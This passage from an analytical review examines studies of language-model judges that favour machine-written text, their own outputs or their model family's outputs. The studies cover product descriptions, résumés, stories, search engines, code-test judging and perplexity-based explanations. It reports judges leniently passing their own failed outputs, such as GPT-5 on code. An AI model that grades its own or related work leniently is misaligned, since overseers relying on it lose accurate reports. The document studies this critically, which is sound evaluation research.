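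Żatuchin used a permutation test to see whether such a difference could be due to chance. There are 120 ways to match five judges with five generators, and only one matches every judge with its own text. If authorship makes no difference beyond the generator and judge effects, the true matching should look like any of the others. For products, 29 of the 120 matchings gave a difference at least as large as the true one, so p = 29/120, or about 0.24. The lowest p-value the test can produce is 1/120, or about 0.008.

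| Experiment | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Own-model term, points | p | Same-vendor term, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 | −1.2 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 | −1.6 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 | −3.9 |
| Pooled | | | +1.9 | 0.14 | −2.2 |

The 95% interval for the pooled own-model term runs from −0.8 to +4.6 points. A true effect of 3.4 points would have shown up in 80% of simulated repetitions, so the result can't exclude an effect of two or three points, but it does exclude anything close to the size of the shared preference, which for GPT-4's product descriptions exceeded the human figure by 41 to 59 points depending on the judge. A cruder check is to count how often the judge that liked a generator's set of texts most was the model that had written them. This happened in four of the 15 sets across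 the three experiments, and chance alone would give three.

The same-vendor term measures whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored each other's texts. All three estimates are negative, but the test included only one pair of models from the same company, so it had almost no power and can't show whether models favor texts by other models from the same vendor.

The film result is the weak point because a self-preference of 5.4 points would matter, but the film data could reliably detect only effects of 8.5 points or more. In a regression that treats the choices on separate items as independent, the pooled own-model effect is nearly four standard errors above zero, mostly because of films. Żatuchin rejects that regression because the results vary far more between cells than independent choices would. In three runs of the same film comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's summary 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.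 Because repeating a measurement can move it by 16 points, five own-text cells can easily come out high by chance.

That objection is sound, but it leaves the question open for films. Films are also the only case where the generator wrote from memory, so a judge that read its own summary might have preferred it because it matched what the judge had learned about the plot. If the 5.4 points are real, this match could explain them as well as a preference for its own prose could.

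Żatuchin declares a commercial interest as the head of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI search engines describe brands. Whether models share the same preferences is relevant to that business. The counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

The judges showed almost no extra preference for their own model's text, and Llama, Mixtral and Qwen chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Recognition of the judge's own text therefore can't be the main cause of these results. The simplest version of the perplexity explanation also predicts an advantage for a judge's own text. It could still be right if the five models found one another's descriptions about as predictable as their own, but nobody measured this in the experiment.

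The generator effect combines everything that makes a model's texts attractive to all the judges, so the analysis can't separate the possible causes. GPT-4's descriptions may have been predictable to every judge, written in a manner that every judge's post-training rewarded, or free of the markers that some human texts contain. Any of these would produce the same high number in the table. Adding more judges would measure the shared preference more precisely without showing which property causes it. To find the cause, an experimenter has to measure the properties or change them one at a time.

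More models would make the own-model term easier to detect, though. Żatuchin calculates that a new study with five models and 200 choices per cell would detect a five-point effect 66% of the time. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per cell would raise that to 85%, while using eight models with 200 choices per cell would raise it to 86%.

### An own-text effect in question answering

The same test gives a different result for *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 answered questions and could rely on either a retrieved passage or a generated one. The own-model term was large, and p was 1/24, the lowest possible value with four models.

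Much of this effect also appeared with text by the other model in the same family. On the experiment's scale of reliance on the generated passage, models averaged 0.595 for their own passages, 0.555 for that model's passages and 0.393 for passages from the other family. When the fit includes a separate term for family, the estimated effect is +0.203 for a model's own text and +0.163 for text by the other model in its family. The second estimate is quite uncertain (p = 0.17) because there are only two families.

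The readers may have relied on these passages because they agreed with them, but similarity to the question may also have played a part. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* reports that generated passages resembled the question more closely than retrieved ones did. For Llama 2 13B on one set of questions, the overlap in wording with the question was 0.19 for generated passages and 0.12 for retrieved ones of nearly the same length. This could help explain why readers favored generated passages in general, but it would explain the advantage of a reader's own passages only if those were closer to the question than other models' passages. Shared belief remains the more natural explanation for the family pattern.

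### Résumés

A larger study seems at first to contradict the finding of no self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang used 2,245 human-written résumés from before the wide use of language models. Each began with a summary of the candidate, typically about 50 words long. The researchers removed this summary, had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and asked the same model which summary was stronger. The model saw only the two summaries, in random order.

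Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones. The full paper reports the share of choices for the model's own summary minus the share for the human one. This difference ranged from 26 to 98 percentage points, so models chose their own summary in 63% to 99% of pairs. After statistical adjustment for quality, it was 67 to 82 points for the larger models, or about 84% to 91% of pairs. The abstract published in October 2025 gives a different range, 68% to 92%.

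The adjustment uses features such as word count, emotional tone, pronouns and the share of long words, along with measures of similarity to the rest of the résumé. These reflect style as much as quality, so if a learned style causes the preference, controlling for them removes part of the effect being studied. Any quality they miss stays in the estimate. The human check is easier to interpret. Three annotators judged each comparison, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators thought the human one was better.

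These results don't show that the models favored their own text because it was their own. Each judge compared human summaries only with summaries it had written itself, so a shared preference for machine text would produce the same results. The same problem affects the paper's simulated hiring process, in which candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than those with human-written summaries. Candidates who used another model might have done just as well.

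Xu, Li and Jiang also had three of the models compare their own summaries with each other's. They report the results as differences in selection, which the table converts into shares of pairs.

| Model A and model B | Judge A chooses A's summary | Judge B chooses A's summary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 49% |

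DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries. DeepSeek chose them 64% of the time, which looks like self-preference on its own, but GPT-4o chose them slightly more often. If both models favored their own text, DeepSeek would have chosen its summaries more often than GPT-4o did.

The two pairs with Llama fit self-preference in the other model. But Llama chose each kind of summary about half the time, as it also would if it could not tell the summaries apart or chose mostly by their position. The gap between the two judges would then come from Llama's lack of discrimination.

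After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek still favored its own summaries over Llama's by 15.5 points and over GPT-4o's by 12 points, while GPT-4o still favored DeepSeek's over its own. When the researchers instead used human verdicts to control for quality, none of the three models significantly favored its own summaries over another model's. That test was very imprecise, and the interval for Llama against GPT-4o ran from −22 to +47 points.

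In a second version of the experiment, the models revised the human summary instead of writing a new one, and were told to keep the candidate's experience and qualifications unchanged. The preference for the revised version over the human original was generally smaller but still exceeded 90 points for some models, so differences in facts probably don't explain it. The comparisons between models were less stable. DeepSeek's adjusted preference for its own text rose from 12 to 23.2 points against GPT-4o and fell from 15.5 to 8.5 against Llama.

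The paper attributes the bias to self-recognition and presents two remedies aimed at it. One was to instruct the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. This lowered the bias against human summaries from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek and from 79 to 30 for Llama. But the instruction refers to AI writing in general, not the judge's own, and focusing on content should weaken a preference for style whether or not the judge recognizes its own writing.

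The other remedy added the votes of two small Llama models to the judge's, which reduced GPT-4o's figure to 30 points. Adding two judges with little or no preference for machine text would reduce a bias from any cause, so this result does not identify the cause either.

### Stories by newer models

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* uses more recent generators. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 short stories, which the researchers compared with 100 human stories from a Reddit forum. Llama 3.3 70B scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, one quality at a time. Llama is a Meta model and none of the stories came from one, so any preference for machine stories can't be self-preference or same-family preference.

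The judge gave the machine stories higher average scores on all eleven qualities. The 115 human raters' scores showed a significant difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favor of the machine stories. On novelty, the judge put the machine stories 0.70 points ahead and people put them 0.15 ahead. On fluency, the judge put them 0.57 ahead and people 0.19.

For overall creativity, however, the judge's lead was 0.10 points and the human raters' lead was 0.11. These similar figures don't show agreement, because the judge gave every machine story a perfect 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90, so 0.10 was the largest lead the scale allowed. With scores this close to the maximum, the size of the judge's preference on several qualities is unknown. The perfect scores also hide any preference for one vendor's stories over another's.

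The human comparison is also flawed. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in English and Italian, with the human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro. Raters who chose the Italian versions therefore read human plots in a machine's wording, which would make any difference in style harder to notice. The two sets of stories were also written from different prompts, so some of the difference may come from the premises.

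Still, the result extends the shared preference to texts by five companies' late-2025 models, though not to newer judges. The judges in the product, résumé and story experiments all date from 2023 or 2024. Popov's 2026 comparison used current models as judges, but its texts were all machine-written, so it can't show whether those models favor machine writing over human writing.

Older judges did not favor machine text in every task either, as Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's passages showed. Queneau, an accomplished stylist, retold one anecdote in many deliberately odd styles, and polished, explicit text may have little advantage when the task calls for something else.

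### Shared rules in AI search engines

Comparing AI search engines is another way to examine how much models from different vendors agree. These systems find several web pages and write an answer that cites them, drawing more on some pages than on others. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built three such engines on small models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. For each question, they took the pages the engine had used most and least, and asked a language model to explain the difference. They condensed thousands of these explanations into a list of rules for each engine, such as covering all the main aspects of a topic.

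They then labeled the rules with keywords and compared the lists. On research questions, Gemini and GPT shared 79% of the keywords that appeared in either list, and Claude shared 84% with each of them. These percentages match 15 and 16 keywords out of 19, so the difference may be a single keyword. Language models also wrote the explanations and condensed them into rules, and the way they describe things may have made the lists look more alike than the engines' behavior was.

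A more direct test was to rewrite a page according to the rules and see whether the engine used it more. Pages rewritten by Gemini's rules also did better with GPT and Claude, though each engine responded best to its own rules. Żatuchin puts this advantage at 1% to 8%.

The experiment did not compare human with machine writing, but it offers weak evidence about the effect of machine rewriting by itself. Each engine drew on five pages, so an average page supplied about a fifth of the answer. On research questions, older methods that also had a language model rewrite the page raised its score with the Gemini engine from 20 to between 21 and 28. Rewriting by the learned rules raised it to 44. Most of the gain therefore depended on what the model changed, not just on having a model rewrite the page.

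The rules varied more with the subject than with the vendor. For Gemini, the list of rules for shopping questions shared only 35% to 40% of its keywords with the lists for more general questions. The shopping rules put more emphasis on step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations, while the research rules put more on explaining causes and mechanisms.

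## Extra favor for a model's own text and its family's text

When every text in a comparison is machine-written, a general preference for machine writing helps them all equally, so any remaining favor must depend on which model is judging which text. Żatuchin found no detectable favor of this kind when models chose between human and machine text. It does appear in experiments that use only machine-written texts, but its size varies greatly with the judge and the task.

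### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni and colleagues designed their experiment to measure same-family preference alone. Models from four families (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts from public chatbot tests. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge scored its own output. An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its support is its average score over the two orders.

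Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families can give a misleading picture of bias. By that measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge looks neutral. But the other three judges also gave Qwen's answers the most support and Yi's the least, so an unbiased judge from the Qwen family would have favored Qwen's answers too.

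The better comparison is to keep the answers fixed, change the judge, and check whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than the other three judges do.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Own judge's support for other families | Gap within one judge | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
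| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

A little algebra shows what each gap measures. Write the support that judge j gives family c as

support(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is how good the family's answers are in the eyes of all the judges, and g(j, c) is whatever is particular to this judge and this family. Both are deviations that add up to zero over the four families, so the average for the other three families is always minus one third of the value for the first. The gap within one judge is therefore 4/3 × (b + g), which mixes quality with bias. In the gap between judges, b is the same on both sides and drops out, leaving 4/3 × g.

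The data fit this closely. The gap within one judge correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability, estimated from all wins and losses, while the gap between judges correlated at −0.24. A correlation over four families means little by itself, but the algebra explains why the first one is so high.

All four families gained 3.4 to 8.4 points when the judge came from the same family. The average gain was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

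These lifts somewhat overstate each judge's own bias, because favoring one answer in a pair means disfavoring the other. If the Qwen judge favors Qwen, it gives Llama's answers less support than a neutral judge would, which makes the Llama judge seem to favor Llama more by comparison. If each judge adds a fixed number of points to its own family in every pair where that family appears, the published lifts correspond to a bias of 6 or 7 points for Qwen, Gemma and Yi, but only about 1 point for Llama.

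Awuni and colleagues also used human verdicts to check whether quality explained the effect. Two researchers who did not know which model wrote each answer agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. On the 248 of these that could be matched to the judges' verdicts, controlling for the human verdicts changed the family effect from 0.370 to 0.382 in log odds.

This check is weaker than it looks. Every pair went to all four judges, so the answer people preferred came from the judge's own family exactly as often as the answer they rejected. Controlling for human preference therefore can't remove much of a family effect. The comparison between judges had already accounted for answers that everyone finds better. Neither method can rule out that a judge detects real merits in its family's answers that the other judges miss.

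The effect also appeared in a second run with smaller but uncompressed judges, where it averaged 6.6 points. All 72 analyses of the main data gave a positive estimate, from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The size of the effect depends on which judges are included, since removing the Qwen judge cut the average to 3.7 points. The average also includes many ties, because 55.4% of pairs were counted as ties after the judge reversed its choice when the order changed.

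A preference of this size can change results. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, the panel reached a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs.

### Likelihood and the family preference

Awuni and colleagues also tested how far the lower perplexity of same-family answers accounts for the extra support.

Their regression predicted an answer's support from whether it came from the judge's family, while controlling for quality, length and general similarity of style. The family coefficient was 0.299, enough to raise support from 50% to about 57%. They then added the answer's likelihood advantage, which is its average log likelihood under the judge minus the competing answer's. The family coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, enough to raise support from 50% to about 53%. The likelihood advantage strongly predicted support, and the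 remaining family effect was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

This result closely links perplexity with same-family preference, but it does not prove mediation, in which the family relationship makes text more predictable and that predictability makes the judge favor it. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge this and call the 61% descriptive.

The main problem is that models from one family train on much of the same data and go through similar post-training. This could make a sibling's answers predictable to the judge and, separately, train the judge to favor their style. Likelihood would then be a proxy for family membership, so adding it to the regression would shrink the family coefficient even if predictability had no effect on the judge's decisions. The coefficient should also shrink if the learned-style explanation is right, because a preference-trained model's likelihood already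 includes the learned reward.

The 61% is also hard to interpret as a share of the cause, because in a regression on log odds, adding any good predictor of the outcome can change the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. Adding the human verdicts, for example, raised the family coefficient slightly. Such shifts are usually upward, so they probably don't explain the fall.

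The error could also run in the opposite direction, because the likelihood measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer and may have missed part of the familiarity. In that case, some of the remaining 0.116 could also be a perplexity effect.

The control for style does little to distinguish between the explanations. It used numerical summaries of whole texts to measure their broad similarity in meaning and manner, and this similarity did not predict the judges' verdicts (p = 0.91). According to the paper, the control does not measure specific features such as lists, formatting or hedging, which are central to assistant style.

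Awuni and colleagues propose a direct test that varies how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. Their own experiment only observed existing differences.

### Shared data and components

Researchers usually define a family by vendor or product name, but the favor may depend on shared training instead. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that can read images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

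Koyama and colleagues standardized the average scores first within each judge and then within each caption writer, to adjust for lenient judges and good writers. After this adjustment, all twelve models scored their own captions higher than expected. The excess ranged from 0.49 to 3.02 standard deviations when the judges had reference captions.

These units measure how unusual a score is, not the difference in marks. A small difference can look large when the other judges mostly agree about a writer, and a single outlier among them can make a large difference look small. The lowest figure, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, nearly doubled when Koyama and colleagues left out one judge that had scored its captions very harshly.

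Four of the models were built on Qwen language models. Of the twelve scores they gave one another, nine were above expectation, which ranks near the top of the 495 possible groups of four. One of the four, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, so the pattern isn't limited to one vendor's models. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, favored two of its successors. One reused its component for connecting images to language and some of its training data, and the other used training data generated by a LLaVA model.

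Shared data or components would explain these cases well, but nobody has tested this by retraining a model without them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other's text, and their vendors have not disclosed enough about training to show what the two models might share. Under both the perplexity and learned-style explanations, models with similar training would favor each other's text, so this pattern is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

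### Failures that judges let pass

Self-preference is easier to separate from quality when a program can determine the right verdict. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve models this way, each serving as both generator and judge. Their ratio, introduced earlier, compares how often a judge passes its own failed outputs with how often it passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

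The code data had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether a program passed each test. The medical data had conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check those criteria, so a majority vote of five models served as the reference.

| Judge | Own failures passed, code | Unrelated models' failures passed, code | Ratio, code | Ratio, medical |
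|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures on code but hardly any by unrelated models. The ratio between the two rates is 20-fold largely because the rate for unrelated models is so low. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, but its two rates differ by 20 percentage points, more than GPT-oss-120B's 17.

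The two ratios below 1 on code are compatible with no bias, since both intervals include 1. On the medical conversations, the ratios for Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout (0.80) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90) were clearly below 1, so these judges judged their own failures more strictly. On a third set of tasks that checked simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1. GPT-5's was 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria, and its interval was 0.48 to 2.53.

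### How much of the 20-fold ratio is self-preference

GPT-5 also wrote the best code in the group, passing 94% of the tests. Its few failures may be subtle and hard for any judge to spot, which could explain part of the ratio.

A majority vote of five judges from different families supports this. The vote wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as unrelated models' failures, although GPT-5 was only one of the five judges. Difficulty therefore probably accounts for a factor of up to about 4.

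It doesn't account for everything. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups but was zero in the easiest. In a separate comparison, they used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. On those tests, GPT-5 marked its own failures as passes 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the other model. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5's mistakes may still have been less obvious.

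The paper's same-family ratio for GPT-5 may include GPT-5's preference for its own text. GPT-5's only relative in the experiment was GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and the published ratio of 11.91 is supposedly based on that model's failures alone. But the paper also reports that GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.49 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's. Dividing GPT-5's ratio for its own failures, 20.15, by 5.49 gives a same-family ratio of 3.67. The average of 20.15 and 3.67 is 11.91, so the two figures would agree if the published ratio averaged in GPT-5's own failures.

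If the same correction applies to GPT-oss-120B, its same-family ratio rises from the published 8.95 to 11.93. The two models can then be compared on the same failures, as in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues:

| Whose failures | Ratio when GPT-5 judges | Ratio when GPT-oss-120B judges | Own model compared with relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's | 20.15 | 11.93 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-oss-120B's | 3.67 | 5.97 | 1.6 times |

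Each model was about 1.7 times as lenient toward its own failures as its relative was toward the same failures. GPT-5's 20-fold ratio therefore breaks down, very roughly, into factors of 4 for difficulty, 3 for family and 1.7 for its own authorship. This breakdown rests on one pair of models and an inferred correction, but it suggests that most of the ratio is not self-preference in the narrow sense.

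Models may favor text from their own family because related models make the same mistakes. A model that misread a line of code while writing it may misread it again while checking it, and so may a related model with similar training. In that case, the judge would be agreeing with what the text says more than preferring its style.

### Length, perplexity and self-recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested length, perplexity and self-recognition as possible causes by recalculating the ratio among outputs with similar values of each. They tested length for all twelve judges, but perplexity and self-recognition only for the nine with downloadable weights, so those two tests can't explain GPT-5's result.

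On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of judges' own outputs and 5.32 for the longest. On the medical conversations it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on the simple instructions it showed no steady trend. Long programs are harder to check, according to the paper, so judges may rely more on a general impression of them, and the result does not show that judges like length itself.

To control for perplexity, the researchers divided all outputs into four groups by how predictable they were to each judge. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 within each group. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on the medical conversations and 0.94 on the simple instructions. They concluded that controlling for perplexity does not eliminate self-preference.

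That conclusion holds for code, but the test is coarse, because a judge's own outputs can still be more predictable than other outputs in the same group. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios. The paper also does not report the nine judges' combined ratio before grouping, so the test shows that some effect remained but not how much perplexity explained. It is therefore compatible with the result from Awuni and colleagues, in which likelihood statistically accounted for much, but not all, of the family effect.

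The clearest difference was between outputs a judge recognized as its own and those it did not. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio for a judge's own outputs was 1.88 when the judge identified them as its own and 0.72 when it did not. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on the medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on the simple instructions, where the intervals overlapped.

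The self-recognition explanation predicts the split on code, but the split doesn't show whether recognition causes the preference or the reverse, because judges may be more willing to claim programs as their own if they think the programs are correct. The combined figures could also reflect differences between judges, if those with a strong self-preference happened to claim more of their outputs.

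### When the judge can't tell which answer is right

Much of what earlier studies measured as self-preference may have been good judgment or uncertainty. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong judges' preference for their own answers was largely justified. It also found that unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge itself had answered badly.

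A model that can't solve a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and subtracted the probability that the judge chose that one.

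On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%, a self-preference of 19.3 points. On math problems, Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 32.9% and other models' wrong answers 37.6%.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the original measure, which was the full probability that a judge would choose its own inferior answer. A judge that chose at random would have scored 50% before the correction and zero after it. The 89.6% therefore doesn't apply to the estimates by Awuni and colleagues or Pombal and colleagues, who had already subtracted or divided out a comparison with other models' text.

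After correction, the median self-preference across the paper's 54 combinations of judge and task was about 3 points, with values from −23 to +23. In the Qwen 2.5 series, self-preference grew with model size. On the exam questions, it was 2.8 points for the 3B model, 10.3 for the 7B, 12.9 for the 14B, 17.1 for the 32B and 19.3 for the 72B.

The most negative values came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries, the task in which Panickssery and colleagues first linked self-preference to self-recognition. Both models chose another model's inferior summary more often than their own. However, GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, and the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, so some substitutes may have been better than the summaries they replaced.

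Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, although these estimates were less precise. This suggests that agreement with the judge's beliefs was not the main cause of the remaining effect. The results also changed little when they excluded substitutes from the judge's own model family.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced unjustified self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects after their correction, including increases in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 at higher reasoning settings.

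### Judges that disfavor their own answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing answers that had received similar scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by twenty other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were at most 0.25 apart on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged its own answer against the similarly scored ones, with each pair shown in both orders. They counted how often the model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

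Of the twenty models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored the other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. The average difference from baseline across all the models was only +1.7 points.

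The method has the same weakness as comparing support within one judge. The baseline measures how consistently a model chooses between other models' answers, but not how other judges treat the answers in question. If every judge preferred the style of LongCat's answers in direct comparisons, LongCat would appear to favor itself. The equal scores reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the rank correlation between the two scoring models was only moderate (0.66). The positive and negative results may therefore partly reflect how attractive each model's answers were in general. Yang and colleagues also note that they did not separate self-preference from same-family preference.

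Even so, the average is close to the 3-point median from Roytburg and colleagues and to Żatuchin's statistically insignificant 1.9 points. A typical judge's unexplained favor for its own text is probably a few percentage points, no larger than the same-family preference Awuni and colleagues measured. A few judges show much more on particular tasks, such as GPT-5 on code and the larger Qwen models on exam questions.

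Perplexity alone can't easily explain why some judges disfavor their own text, because if predictability decided the verdict, nearly every judge would favor itself. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 really does disfavor its own answers, something else must outweigh their familiarity.

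## Perplexity tested in model judges and search rankers

Wataoka and colleagues first claimed that model judges favor their own text because it is more predictable to them. They used Chatbot Arena, a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two chatbots' answers to the same request. Eight of those chatbots also served as judges, so each judged some pairs that included its own answer, and its verdicts could be compared with the human ones.

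### A bias score for GPT-4

Their bias score compares how often the judge agrees with people when they preferred its answer and when they preferred the other one:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people did)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other chatbot's answer (0.425). The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight judges.

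By the same counts, GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs and people picked GPT-4's answer in 1,960, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The 52-point figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4 picked its own answer 52 points too often.

The score is much larger because it can be high even for an unbiased judge whose answers are usually better. Suppose a chatbot's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and the human rater and the judge each identify the better answer 85% of the time, independently. When people pick the chatbot's answer, the judge agrees 84% of the time. When they pick the other answer, they are wrong 61% of the time, and the judge agrees only 42% of the time. The bias score is then 0.42, even though the judge has no self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so much of its 0.520 score could have arisen this way.

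### Own and other answers at equal perplexity

To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both answers in each pair, A and B, given the user's request, and took the difference. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and calculated how often the judge and people picked answer A in each bin. If predictability affects a judge's choices more than people's, the judge's choices should change more from bin to bin. They clearly did for four of the six judges with available perplexities: Koala, an Open Assistant model and two sizes of Vicuna.

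They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. The same four judges picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers with the same perplexity difference. This is the main evidence for the perplexity explanation, because a judge that recognized and favored its own writing should have picked it more often in that comparison.

The evidence has several gaps, however. Of the four judges that fit the pattern, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B markedly preferred their own answers. The analysis left out GPT-4 because its perplexity was unavailable. All six judges were small models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose choices also depended on perplexity more than people's did. But the collection contained no answers by these models, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison between a judge's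 own answers and others'.

More predictable answers also tend to be better. A garbled or irrelevant answer is both hard to predict and bad, so a good judge will usually reject it. Comparing the judge with people helps, but individual users' votes are noisy, which weakens the link between their choices and any property of the answers, including quality. A judge that applied the same standards as people, but more consistently, would therefore also seem more sensitive to perplexity.

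Chatbot Arena pairs contain only machine-written answers, so the result can support an explanation of self-preference but doesn't directly show why judges choose machine text over human text. Later results on self-preference were mixed. Likelihood statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured, but Pombal and colleagues still found some self-preference on code among outputs with similar perplexity.

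### English answers and perplexity

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether model judges favor English answers over answers in other languages only because English has lower perplexity for them. They used a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect option, sometimes in different languages, and was told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English option, whether or not it was correct.

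A model may assign an exam option high perplexity only because it would have phrased the answer differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each judge answer the question freely, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in the judge's phrasing. They computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

The difference in log perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Some language bias remained at equal perplexity. For the same perplexity difference, M-Prometheus-14B, a model built to judge text in many languages, favored an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Adding language to a regression on perplexity improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

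Both results have limitations. A judge that knows the right answer will find it predictable and also choose it, so part of the correlation probably reflects knowledge rather than a preference for predictable text. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting step adds noise to the perplexities, which would make the remaining language effect look larger. Averages per token are also hard to compare across languages, because models split words from rarer languages into more pieces. Still, the correlation is weak, so these judges probably did not decide mainly by perplexity.

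### Source bias in search rankers

Retraining a model with one thing changed is a better test than correlating its choices with perplexity. Outsiders can't do this with commercial chat models, but they can with search rankers, which are much smaller. A typical neural ranker starts from a language model such as Google's BERT (2018). It turns the query and each passage into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings. To score a passage's relevance, it multiplies the passage's list by the query's, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

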